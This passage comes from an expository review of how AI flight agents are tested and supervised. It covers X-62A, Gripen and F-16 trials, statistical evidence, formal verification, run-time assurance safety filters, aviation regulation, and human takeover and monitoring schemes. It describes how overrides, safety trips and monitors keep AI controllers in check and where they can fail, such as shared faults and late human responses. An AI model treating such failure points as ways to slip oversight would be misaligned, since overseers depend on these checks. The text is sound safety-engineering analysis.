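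An AI agent should never be able to override its safety filter. Unlike a pilot, it has no independent view out of the window. An agent that could switch off the filter would also have to be verified as thoroughly as the filter itself, and run-time assurance is meant to avoid that work. On the X-62A, the safety trips can override the agent, and the safety pilot can disengage it even when no limit is near.

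## Test flights of AI-controlled fighter aircraft

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in 2024 with a human pilot at the controls. AI agents had been flying that jet since December 2022, and others have since flown Sweden's Gripen E fighter and F-16s from the regular US fleet. These trials are good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can fly a full-size fighter under supervision, but the published results contain much less about how well it would perform in combat.

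### From simulation to flight

Developers usually start with a simplified simulation that can run billions of practice missions. The best agents then move on to slower, more detailed simulations of the aircraft. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, the test pilot Gregory Search (2025) describes the later stages in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program. After testing their agents in software alone, teams ran hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real aircraft hardware to a simulated flight. These tests can expose timing faults before takeoff, such as the slow measurements that the developers of the interception drone discovered only after failed flights.

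During a test flight, the opponent may be simulated. Test teams distinguish between live aircraft, virtual aircraft that a person flies in a ground simulator, and constructive aircraft that exist only in a computer. If the opponent is virtual or constructive, software sends its simulated position to the agent. The jet can't collide with the opponent, and the team has to pay to fly only one aircraft.

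ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, and the F-16's flight control system turned those inputs into movements of the control surfaces, as it does for a human pilot. But the agents did not have to find their opponents. According to Search, they received the other aircraft's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second. He says there are so few flights because each campaign took months of planning by dozens of organizations and the flight time cost millions of dollars.

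### Planning a test around its hazards

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) works out the safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A safety filter would correct commands that could cause a collision or take the wingman out of the test area.

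The hazard analysis for Have Leash uses Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers accidents caused by bad design, misunderstandings and human error as well as by broken parts. The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission, and then list the hazards that could lead to them. They list six for Have Leash: flying too close to something, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, maneuvering too violently, losing the test data and failing to carry out the plan. Lost data counts as a hazard partly because the crew would have to take the risk of flying again.

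Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who and what controls the aircraft, and examine each command in it. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller gives it in the wrong situation.
- The controller fails to give it when it is necessary.
- It comes too early or too late.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

For example, the safety pilot might take over too late because the lead aircraft was out of sight. The analysts look for causes like this and write requirements to prevent them. In Have Leash, the wingman should stay level with or below the lead when they are within 500 feet of each other, so that the safety pilot can see the lead.

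That rule is one of several soft constraints, which the agent should respect but the filter does not enforce. Another keeps the wingman's nose behind the lead's tail. The gap is

$$d = R\cos|\theta| - L_{\text{lead}} - L_{\text{wing}}$$

where R is the horizontal distance between the aircraft's reference points and θ is the wingman's angle from directly behind the lead. The two lengths run from each reference point to the lead's tail and the wingman's nose. Within 500 feet, the gap should be at least 50 feet. If both lengths are 25 feet, a wingman 200 feet away has a gap of 123 feet at an angle of 30 degrees, but only 50 feet at 60 degrees. Developers can train the agent to respect these constraints, and the safety pilot watches for violations in flight.

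The aircraft would have three layers of protection. The filter handles collisions and airspace, the safety trips monitor quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and the safety pilot is the last layer. Hobbs and colleagues planned to test the filter with a scripted controller as well as with the neural network. This is sensible because a failure with a predictable script would suggest that the filter was at fault.

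The analysis also identifies weaknesses that the layers share. Losing GPS could contribute to both a collision and a departure from the permitted airspace, the two hazards the filter is meant to prevent. A distracted, overloaded or unconscious pilot could contribute to five of the six hazards. The plan allows only daylight flights in clear weather, with no hostile aircraft, and relies on someone noticing if conditions go beyond those it covers. STPA produces requirements rather than probabilities, so it can make a test safer but does not estimate how safe it is.

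### The Air Combat Evolution dogfights

ACE began in simulation. In August 2020, the winning agent in a virtual competition beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. But Defense News (2024) reports that these early agents had not yet learned to follow combat training rules or avoid breaking the jet. The ACE teams then trained their agents to follow these rules and tested whether they did. According to a Defense Department summary quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the teams did this "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that no mathematical proof of the agents' safety was available.

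The X-62A first flew with these agents in December 2022. AFRL counts 12 flights in 16 days, shared between ACE and a separate program for combat at longer range. All the opponents were simulated. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four developers supplied agents, and the program could skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft because it had the X-62A. The team found no major problems, but the flights differed from the simulations in ways that DARPA did not describe.

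In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a crewed F-16. The agents flew defensively at first, then attacked, and some fights started with the X-62A at a disadvantage. Kohler reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had to recognize a dangerous approach well before then.

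Two pilots on board monitored the X-62A and switched between agents. They never had to disengage an agent during the dogfights, but Kohler doesn't report how many automatic safety trips occurred. Two weeks without an intervention is also too little evidence to establish a low failure rate.

The record is harder to interpret because the team kept changing the software, making over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that engineers uploaded some of these changes while the jet was waiting to take off, and that pilots switched between versions of the same agent in flight. The flights therefore provide less evidence about the final version than 21 flights of that version would have.

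Officials declined to publish the number of wins, citing national security. They said the aim was to show that such tests could be safe. James Valpiani, then commandant of the test pilot school, defined trust as achieving the objectives of a fight while complying with established norms for safe flying. According to a DARPA video quoted in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the X-62A never violated those norms. This result is useful, but it does not show whether the aircraft achieved the objectives of its fights.

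### Have Remy and the unexpected turn

In Have Remy, a 2025 project, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force's test pilot school worked on evading missiles. The best published account is in Aerospace America, which interviewed three participants. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with domain randomization. The best agents advanced through medium- and high-fidelity simulations. In the last stage before flight, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the agents perform the maneuvers the students expected to see in the air.

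At least five agents flew the X-62A on about six flights in the fall of 2025. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then responded to a simulated missile. Each run ended when the agent evaded the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points in total, or about 17 per flight.

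The agents mostly used familiar maneuvers, such as rolling the jet upside down and pulling on the stick. But one agent surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the stick to turn left, when a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The push lifted the crew out of their seats, and the turn became a dive.

The physics is straightforward. For a jet with a load factor n (the wing's lift divided by the jet's weight) and a left bank of φ, the sideways and upward accelerations are roughly

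$$a_{\text{left}} = n\, g \sin\varphi, \qquad a_{\text{up}} = g\,(n\cos\varphi - 1)$$

An ordinary left turn with a load factor of n = 3 and a bank angle of φ = 60° accelerates the jet to the left at 2.6 g and upward at 0.5 g. A turn with n = −1 and a right bank of 60° also accelerates it to the left, at about 0.9 g, but downward at 1.5 g. Pilots avoid such negative-g turns because people tolerate negative g poorly. The Guardrails tests had a lower load limit of 0.2 g, which would have ruled out the second turn.

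It is unclear whether this turn was a mistake. It may have been a good way to evade the missile, and it would be less of a problem in an aircraft without people on board. The project set out to test whether behavior learned in simulation carried over to the real jet, so the turn would count as successful transfer if the agent had made the same turn in simulation. The participants all concluded that the learned behavior did carry over. They also said that the focus was not on evading every missile, because some scenarios made evasion impossible.

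### Recreating a flight in simulation

Lockheed Martin describes a "fly-fix-fly" cycle. When an agent behaved unexpectedly in the air, engineers recreated the behavior in simulation, debugged and tested an update there, and loaded it onto the jet. They could do this in hours because the X-62A's safety trips allow each new version to fly without a new airworthiness review.

Recreating the behavior in simulation matters because the same problem can have different causes. If an agent turns too late in flight, the policy may have learned to turn late, or the real jet may roll more slowly than the simulated one. If the simulated agent turns equally late with the same inputs, the policy is probably the cause. If it turns on time, engineers can look for something missing from the simulation, such as a delay. But a simulator that reproduces one flight may still be inaccurate for others, and an update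 that fixes one maneuver can make another worse.

The Aviationist (2026) notes that Lockheed Martin's account does not make clear whether the project alternated between training and flying or went through each stage once. If engineers kept improving the agents on the same scenarios, the later flights would show how well the engineers had corrected known problems, but not how the agents would handle new ones.

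The students also gave feedback on software that measures how closely an agent's behavior in flight matches its performance in simulation. These measurements would be the most direct evidence that what an agent learns in simulation transfers to flight, but Lockheed Martin has not published any.

### Finding a live target with infrared

According to Kohler, people locked onto the targets in the ACE dogfights while the agent flew. In the HAVE HEAT flights in April 2026, the agent did both. An infrared pod on the X-62A detected heat from a crewed T-38 training jet, and the agent used this live data to lock onto the jet and steer toward it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* gives the main result as 27 intercepts on eight flights, citing Lockheed Martin, which supplied both the agent and the pod.

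Intercepting a target using live infrared data was a harder test of the complete system than flying against an opponent whose exact position the agent receives as data. Infrared sensors can lose an aircraft that contrasts too little with the sky, and they measure direction much better than distance. The Air Force's account confirms that the agent intercepted a target using live infrared data, but does not give the number of intercepts.

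The number of attempts is also unpublished, so the success rate behind the 27 intercepts is unknown. Neither organization has defined a successful intercept or disclosed whether the T-38 tried to escape. The tests show that an agent can control a fighter using data from a real sensor, but not how reliably it could do so against a pilot who was trying to stay hidden.

### A switch in regular F-16s

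The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind aircraft, which limits how much testing it can do. The VENOM program therefore modifies standard F-16s so agents can fly them. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying one of these jets in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The modification connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software, and the pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

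DARPA published no flight count or test results, so for now VENOM is mainly evidence that the equipment works. DARPA also didn't mention automatic safety trips like the X-62A's in its announcement. The manual switch protects the aircraft only if the pilot recognizes a problem in time. Valpiani, by then managing the program at DARPA, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. The next phase is supposed to address these questions by testing several agents in combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with sensors and missiles without seeing each other.

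### Two agents on the Gripen E

Saab, the Swedish company that makes the Gripen, had already tested an agent in this kind of combat. The German company Helsing developed the agent, Centaur, and trained it by having it fight copies of itself. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a presentation by the head of Saab's Advanced Programs, describes a weekly cycle. Helsing trained a new version for three or four days, equivalent to about 30 years of flying, and Saab then tested it in a Gripen simulator and reported back. Centaur first flew on May 28, 2025, less than five months after the project started.

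Saab (2025) reports three flights. In the third, on June 3, the Centaur agent flew against a crewed Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and cut off data from the command system to test how the agent performed without it. Centaur flew the aircraft and signaled when the pilot should fire. According to Helsing (2025), a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

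The Gripen E keeps mission software separate from the software that keeps the aircraft flying. Felstead (2025) reports in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* that the jet could therefore fly with Centaur outside military test ranges. If the agent's software crashes, the flight controls should keep working, but the agent can still steer a working aircraft into a bad position.

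Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur. Nilsson's presentation gives a rare published outcome. Under the question of who won, he wrote "50/50…in May". He does not say how many fights there were or whether they took place in the air or in a simulator. If there were only ten fights and each side won five, Centaur's true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

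In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents. According to the company's account in Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, an agent trained for millions of simulated hours controlled a Gripen E in combat beyond visual range. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) adds that the tests had run for about two years and included assessing bomb damage and denying an opponent access to an area. Nilsson told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use and that the remaining obstacle was whether the Swedish procurement agency and air force could absorb them.

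Saab has not published the number of flights or their outcomes, so outsiders can't check this claim. Its new computing center can reportedly simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time older computers took to simulate it 1,200 times. That should speed up training and uncover rare failures, but only failures the simulator can reproduce.

### What the published results leave out

Nearly all accounts of these test flights come from the developers, the military organizations that run or pay for the trials, or journalists relying on those two groups. The Air Force isn't selling the agents, so its confirmation that they flew is more credible than a company's press release. But the Air Force also wants the programs to succeed, and no outside group has published an evaluation based on the flight data.

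None of the programs has published a failure rate or fully explained how it chose its scenarios. Developers naturally fly the agents that did best in simulation, and they might also choose situations those agents handle well. Takeovers are also hard to compare between programs. In ACE, the pilots never disengaged an agent during the dogfights, while in Have Remy the crew took the controls after every run. Some of those runs may have ended because the aircraft exceeded a safety limit, but no breakdown of the reasons is public.

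The evidence that agents transfer from simulation to real aircraft is much stronger than the evidence that they are effective in combat. Agents from several developers have flown two types of fighter, and participants consistently report that the behavior was close enough to the simulations to be useful. To measure effectiveness, a test team would have to choose the scenarios in advance, have both agents and human pilots fly them, and count every run. Keeping win rates secret is understandable because they could help an opponent. Publishing the number of safety trips and takeovers would reveal much less about tactics and would make the safety claims far easier to judge.

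## How much test evidence is enough, and what regulators ask for

Complete records of when the safety systems tripped and when humans took over would make the fighter trials easier to judge, but a few dozen flights still couldn't show that failures are rare.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a system fails on each flight with probability p, and the flights are independent. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

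$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 flights without a failure, for example, the upper bound is about 1%.

DARPA's dogfighting program flew the X-62A 21 times, according to the published count. Some of those flights were dogfights against a crewed F-16, though how many is unpublished, and the safety pilots never had to disengage an agent during them. Even if all 21 flights had gone without a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13%, or about one flight in eight.

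The same rule applies to flight hours. Aviation authorities conventionally expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion hours. To support that figure by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log those hours, and a single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of hours for autonomous control systems.

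For ordinary equipment, engineers get around this by measuring how often each part breaks and calculating how often all the backups would break together. That doesn't work for a neural network with fixed weights, which doesn't wear out. If it responds badly to some input, it will do so every time, and so will any identical copy installed as a backup.

When some trials fail, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true success rate:

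$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Here p̂ is the observed success rate. The Delft team's most reliable racing policy, M23, completed 38 of 43 flights, which gives an interval of about 76% to 95%. The faster M17 completed five of seven, for an interval of 36% to 92%. If the two policies were equally reliable, M17 would still have had at least two of their seven combined failures about a quarter of the time. These flights alone therefore don't show that M17 was more likely to crash.

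### Why most trials count for less

Test flights are seldom independent. Trials on the same day share the weather, the crew, the aircraft and any loose connector. If a program makes six flights with 17 test points each, roughly as Have Remy did, it has 102 results but perhaps far fewer independent ones. A standard correction for m trials per group with correlation ρ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

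With ρ = 0.5, the 102 test points provide about as much evidence as 11 independent trials. If none of the points failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about a quarter, instead of the 3% that 102 independent trials would give.

The calculation is also valid only if future flights resemble the tested ones. A thousand flights in clear daylight provide no statistical evidence about flying at night.

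Software updates weaken the evidence further. The X-62A's engineers made over 100,000 lines of changes across those 21 flights. If the final version flew only the last five, and all five went well, the upper bound for that version would be 45%. Earlier flights still provide some evidence if engineers can show that an update didn't affect the relevant behavior. They can often do this for conventional software by tracing which functions changed. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so it is much harder to show that the relevant behavior stayed the same.

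### Finding and counting rare failures in simulation

Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by searching for failures deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for the collision avoidance system ACAS X, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts, sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. The program earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely, so it tends to find plausible accidents.

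This is a good way to find faults to fix, but it doesn't measure how often they will occur. If the search finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor.

Importance sampling does estimate a rate. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in reality, then give each resulting failure less weight:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{flight } i \text{ fails}\}\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

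Here p(x) is the real probability of conditions x, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation. Suppose a sensor fault occurs on one flight in 100,000 and causes a crash half the time. Ordinary simulation would need 200,000 flights on average to produce one crash. If engineers instead put the fault into half of 1,000 simulated flights, they will see about 250 crashes. Weighting each crash by 0.00001/0.5 gives the correct estimate of five crashes per million flights.

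The estimated crash rate is only as accurate as p(x). If the fault is really ten times as common as p(x) implies, the estimate will be ten times too low. The method can also badly underestimate the risk if the main cause of crashes is something the engineers rarely simulated. And a simulator can't reveal a failure that it doesn't model, such as the saturated accelerometers that caused both of M17's crashes.

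### Proving properties of small networks

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in some range. The simplest version tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit of a network can produce. Take a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1)$$

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 3. The program repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has limits on the final command. If these limits exclude every dangerous command, the proof is complete.

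These limits are often too wide because the method doesn't account for how units depend on each other. If two units always produce the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method allows anything from −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this by considering whether each unit is "off" (producing 0) or "on". A network as large as the Delft drone's, with 192 internal units, has up to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, combinations. Verification programs can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, and in 2017 one called Reluplex proved properties of collision avoidance networks with 300 units. But the computation required can still grow very quickly with network size, and Loon's network had 4,200 internal units.

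A proof about the network's commands also doesn't establish what the aircraft will do. Engineers might prove that a network always commands a right turn when another aircraft is close on the left, but whether the turn avoids a collision depends on how the aircraft responds. They can include a model of the aircraft and calculate every state it could reach, but the uncertainty tends to grow at each step, and a policy that runs 500 times a second takes 5,000 steps in ten seconds. It is hard even to state what to prove about a policy that works from camera images, because nobody has a mathematical definition of every picture that contains a gate.

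### Testing the override instead of the policy

With run-time assurance, most of the test evidence needs to cover the system that overrides the policy. Suppose a policy gets into a dangerous situation once every 100 hours, and the override fails to handle one such situation in 10,000. A breach then occurs about once in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate by flying the whole system would take three million hours without a breach. A test team could instead demonstrate the override's reliability by deliberately triggering it 30,000 times without a failure.

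Real systems have had less testing than that. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in tests without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560 activations, if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies.

The multiplication is valid only if the override is no more likely to fail in the situations that the policy creates. A shared fault, such as a loss of GPS, can violate this condition even if the override's software is completely independent of the policy's. An override also provides no evidence that the policy does its job. That may be acceptable on a test flight, but passenger flights also need evidence that the policy can get the aircraft to its destination.

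No single method is enough, so engineers combine the evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing framework for such arguments to RL. Its example, a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding, is far simpler than an aircraft.

### What aviation authorities accept

Conventional aircraft certification depends on tracing software back to requirements. Engineers start with requirements for the aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and check every step. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that this doesn't work for machine learning, because nobody can trace thousands of network weights back to a requirement. Existing software guidance is therefore inadequate, although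 the FAA expects its broader rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for networks that don't change in service.

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A manufacturer may collect flight data and retrain a learned system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. That would rule out the X-62A practice of loading a new agent within hours, unless assurance became very fast. Checking each version of a learning AI is impossible, so the learning process itself would need assurance. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says it may require new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification.

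The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval, and it excludes reinforcement learning. Aviation engineers grade functions by how critical they are, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. At first, EASA will accept machine learning only at level C or below. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue in June that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The consultation closed in August.

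The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard since 2019. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, the first issue will cover only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), with no learning in service and nothing above level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026. A report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

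This first issue would exclude a learned policy with full control of an airliner because of its training method and its criticality. It would exclude the learner on the Cessna Citation for the same two reasons, and also because that learner changes in flight. Small drones may be an easier place to start. The FAA suggests that level D could be appropriate for some small drone systems even if a failure could cause a loss of control, and it wants to gain experience with small drones and experimental aircraft first. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

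### Human oversight and the EU AI Act

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At level 1, the system assists and a person decides. At level 2, it can act automatically, but a person keeps full oversight and can override it. At level 3, it has full authority, either with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or with no one involved (3B). A fighter agent with a safety pilot on board resembles level 2, and a Loon balloon resembles level 3A. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks that the person have a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of recovery.

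The FAA handles most questions about people and automation under its existing human factors rules. It also insists that AI can't be a copilot or be accountable for anything, since the system's designer is responsible for its performance. The first issue of the joint standard leaves out human factors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible, including the ability to override or stop the system. It affects aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover the agents on the Gripen.

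EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in response to the Act in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as the first step of a longer rulemaking task, and Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, places that task in a phase lasting until 2027. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), says that EASA's newer guidance proposal would allow "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. If binding rules include this provision, a safety filter might count toward human oversight, which would stretch the term's ordinary meaning.

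The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies in stages. Its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. For aircraft, it matters more when aviation rules based on the Act become binding, and in September 2026 EASA still described its specifications as a proposal.

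### Examining air traffic control agents like trainees

When authorities license people, they approve decision-makers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, applied this approach to two software agents in a simulator, adapting the basic course that NATS, the main UK air traffic control provider, gives its trainees. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes with an optimization program. Neither is a learned policy, but the examination would work the same way for a neural network.

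The agents could practice on about 30 exercises. For the examination, each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that the organizers had held back. Instructors watched and wrote reports on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighboring sectors. A certified assessor then used the reports to grade each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

In January 2025, Falcon passed only coordination, and Hawk passed nothing. Hawk's developers revised it using the written comments, for example by making it detect conflicts earlier. In August, Hawk passed everything except safety.

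Neither agent had let aircraft get closer than the required 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. But trainees must also give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. The assessor noted six cases where Hawk failed to do this, plus one unsafe instruction. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows only that the rate is below about two per hour. The examiners learned much more from the same 90 minutes because they judged how the agent kept aircraft apart as well as whether it did.

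Such judgments are useful only if examiners agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, well above chance but far from perfect, and were about as consistent for agents as for trainees.

Hawk's improvement may be partly specific to the test, since the second examination apparently used the same three exercises as the first and Hawk's developers had read the assessor's comments. The examination also left out communication and human factors. A larger problem is that the examination was designed for people. An examiner can assume that a trainee who handles three difficult exercises will also handle many easier situations that the test omits, but software can fail in situations that no person would find difficult. The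 basic course is also only an early stage toward a license for human trainees.

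## How people supervise: roles, alarms and taking over

The instructors who examined Hawk and Falcon watched every minute of each exercise. An agent in regular service may run for months, and few organizations can pay an expert to watch it the whole time. Most organizations therefore have to decide when a person gets involved, and the machine's speed limits their options.

### Five supervisory roles

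| Role | Example | What the person needs | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Google's first system for cooling data centers | The proposed action and its expected effects | Minutes |
| Set goals and limits | Managers of a building's cooling plant | Knowledge of the equipment and of what each limit rules out | Days or weeks, before operation |
| Watch and disengage | Safety pilots on the X-62A | The aircraft's condition and the agent's likely next move | Often a second or two |
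| Help on request | Remote staff for driverless taxis | Camera views and a specific question | Seconds |
| Review afterwards | Audits of recorded sessions | Complete logs of observations, commands and overrides | Days |

Most systems combine several of these roles. The Delft team, for example, could set limits before a race and study the logs afterwards.

In theory, approving each action gives a person the most control. Google tried this from 2016 with software that recommended settings for data-center cooling. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned some better practices from the recommendations but found them too much effort to carry out. The controller that replaced this system acts every five minutes, so approving every action would require 288 approvals a day.

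A safety pilot has less time and a harder judgment to make. A steep dive may be a good evasive maneuver or a fault, and the altimeter reading is the same in both cases. Knowing what the agent usually does helps. The Have Remy crews had watched their agents fly in a simulator beforehand, so they could at least tell when a maneuver was new to them.

### The six steps of a takeover

Suppose that an inspection drone is flying at 15 m/s under a remote supervisor when its position estimate starts to drift. A takeover might go like this, with assumed but plausible times:

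1. Detection: software notices that the camera and the position estimate disagree (1 second).
2. Alert: a message crosses the radio link and an alarm sounds (0.3 seconds).
3. Understanding: the supervisor looks at the screen and works out what is wrong (5 seconds).
4. Decision: the supervisor chooses to stop the drone rather than steer it (2 seconds).
5. Transfer: the command crosses the link, and a backup controller replaces the policy (0.3 seconds).
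6. Stabilization: the drone brakes at 5 m/s² until it hovers (3 seconds).

The drone covers about 150 m before it stops. A faster link would shorten this by only a few meters, because the supervisor spends most of the time understanding the problem and deciding what to do. An alarm that identifies the fault and the time remaining would help more than a beep.

It would help even more if the drone braked as soon as the software detected the fault. It would stop within 38 m, and the supervisor could then take as long as necessary to understand the problem. This works for any machine that has a safe condition to wait in.

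The transfer must make clear who is in control, which is one advantage of a physical switch like the one on the VENOM F-16s. The system can take much longer to stabilize than in this example. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) switched two cooling plants between a learned controller and an ordinary one. They left out the first two hours of data after each handover so that the effects of one controller wouldn't count toward the other's results.

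### Switching without a jolt

Two controllers can both be working properly and still want quite different commands at the moment of the switch. Bumpless transfer means matching the new controller's first command to the old one's last. If the new controller is a PID controller, engineers can do this by resetting its integral term I at the moment of transfer, t₀:

$$I(t_0) = u_{\text{old}}(t_0) - k_p\, e(t_0) - k_d\, \dot{e}(t_0)$$

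For example, suppose a policy holds a cooling valve 70% open while the water is a steady 2 degrees too warm. The backup controller's proportional term adds 5 percentage points per degree, so it contributes 10 points. If the backup's integral term is 20 points when it takes over, the valve will jump from 70% to 30%. Resetting the integral term to 60 points keeps the valve at 70% at the handover, and the backup then moves it gradually while the error persists.

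A person taking over needs the same matching. If software moves an aircraft's control surfaces while the stick stays centered, a pilot who takes over without moving the stick will suddenly center the surfaces. The mechanical link on the Cessna Citation presumably kept the pilots' controls matched to the surfaces.

A backup that takes over from a policy should not start by matching the policy's last command if that command is itself dangerous, such as a full dive.

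### When nobody responds

A supervisor may be busy, asleep or cut off by a lost connection, so the machine needs a safe default that requires no answer. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if one of Aurora's driverless trucks asks for help and gets no response, it carries out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Google's cooling controller automatically falls back to a neutral state if it breaks a safety constraint.

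A safe default works only if the machine can reach it. A car that stops in a fast lane is still in danger, so Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026, they had used it only in training. An aircraft can't stop in midair, but it can circle at a safe altitude until its fuel runs low. By then, someone has to respond or the aircraft has to be able to land itself.

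The default action, like a backup maneuver, has to start in time. A truck going 65 mph travels about 290 m while it waits ten seconds for an answer, and it may pass the last place to pull over.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A policy produces a command for every observation, even one unlike anything in its training. Separate monitors can warn a supervisor of unfamiliar observations, and most compute one of three kinds of score.

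One score measures disagreement among several networks. Engineers train an ensemble, a set of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. As with the cost critics of Hou and colleagues, disagreement suggests that data are scarce. Luo and colleagues used such an ensemble to make their controller cautious. When it was not exploring, it picked the action a with the lowest value of

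$$\mu_E(a) + \alpha\, \sigma_E(a)$$

where μ_E is the ensemble's average prediction of energy use and σ_E is the spread of the predictions. With α = 1, an action predicted to use 520 kW with a spread of 5 beats one predicted to use 500 kW with a spread of 60. However, networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same wrong answer.

Another score is prediction error, the difference between what a model expected and what the sensors then measured:

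$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \lVert \mathbf{x}_{t+1} - f(\mathbf{x}_t, \mathbf{u}_t) \rVert$$

Comparing a machine's predicted motion with its measured motion can reveal a weak motor or ice on a wing, even if every sensor reading looks normal by itself. One of the laptops on the Citation made this kind of comparison. But the prediction error grows only after the fault has affected the machine's motion.

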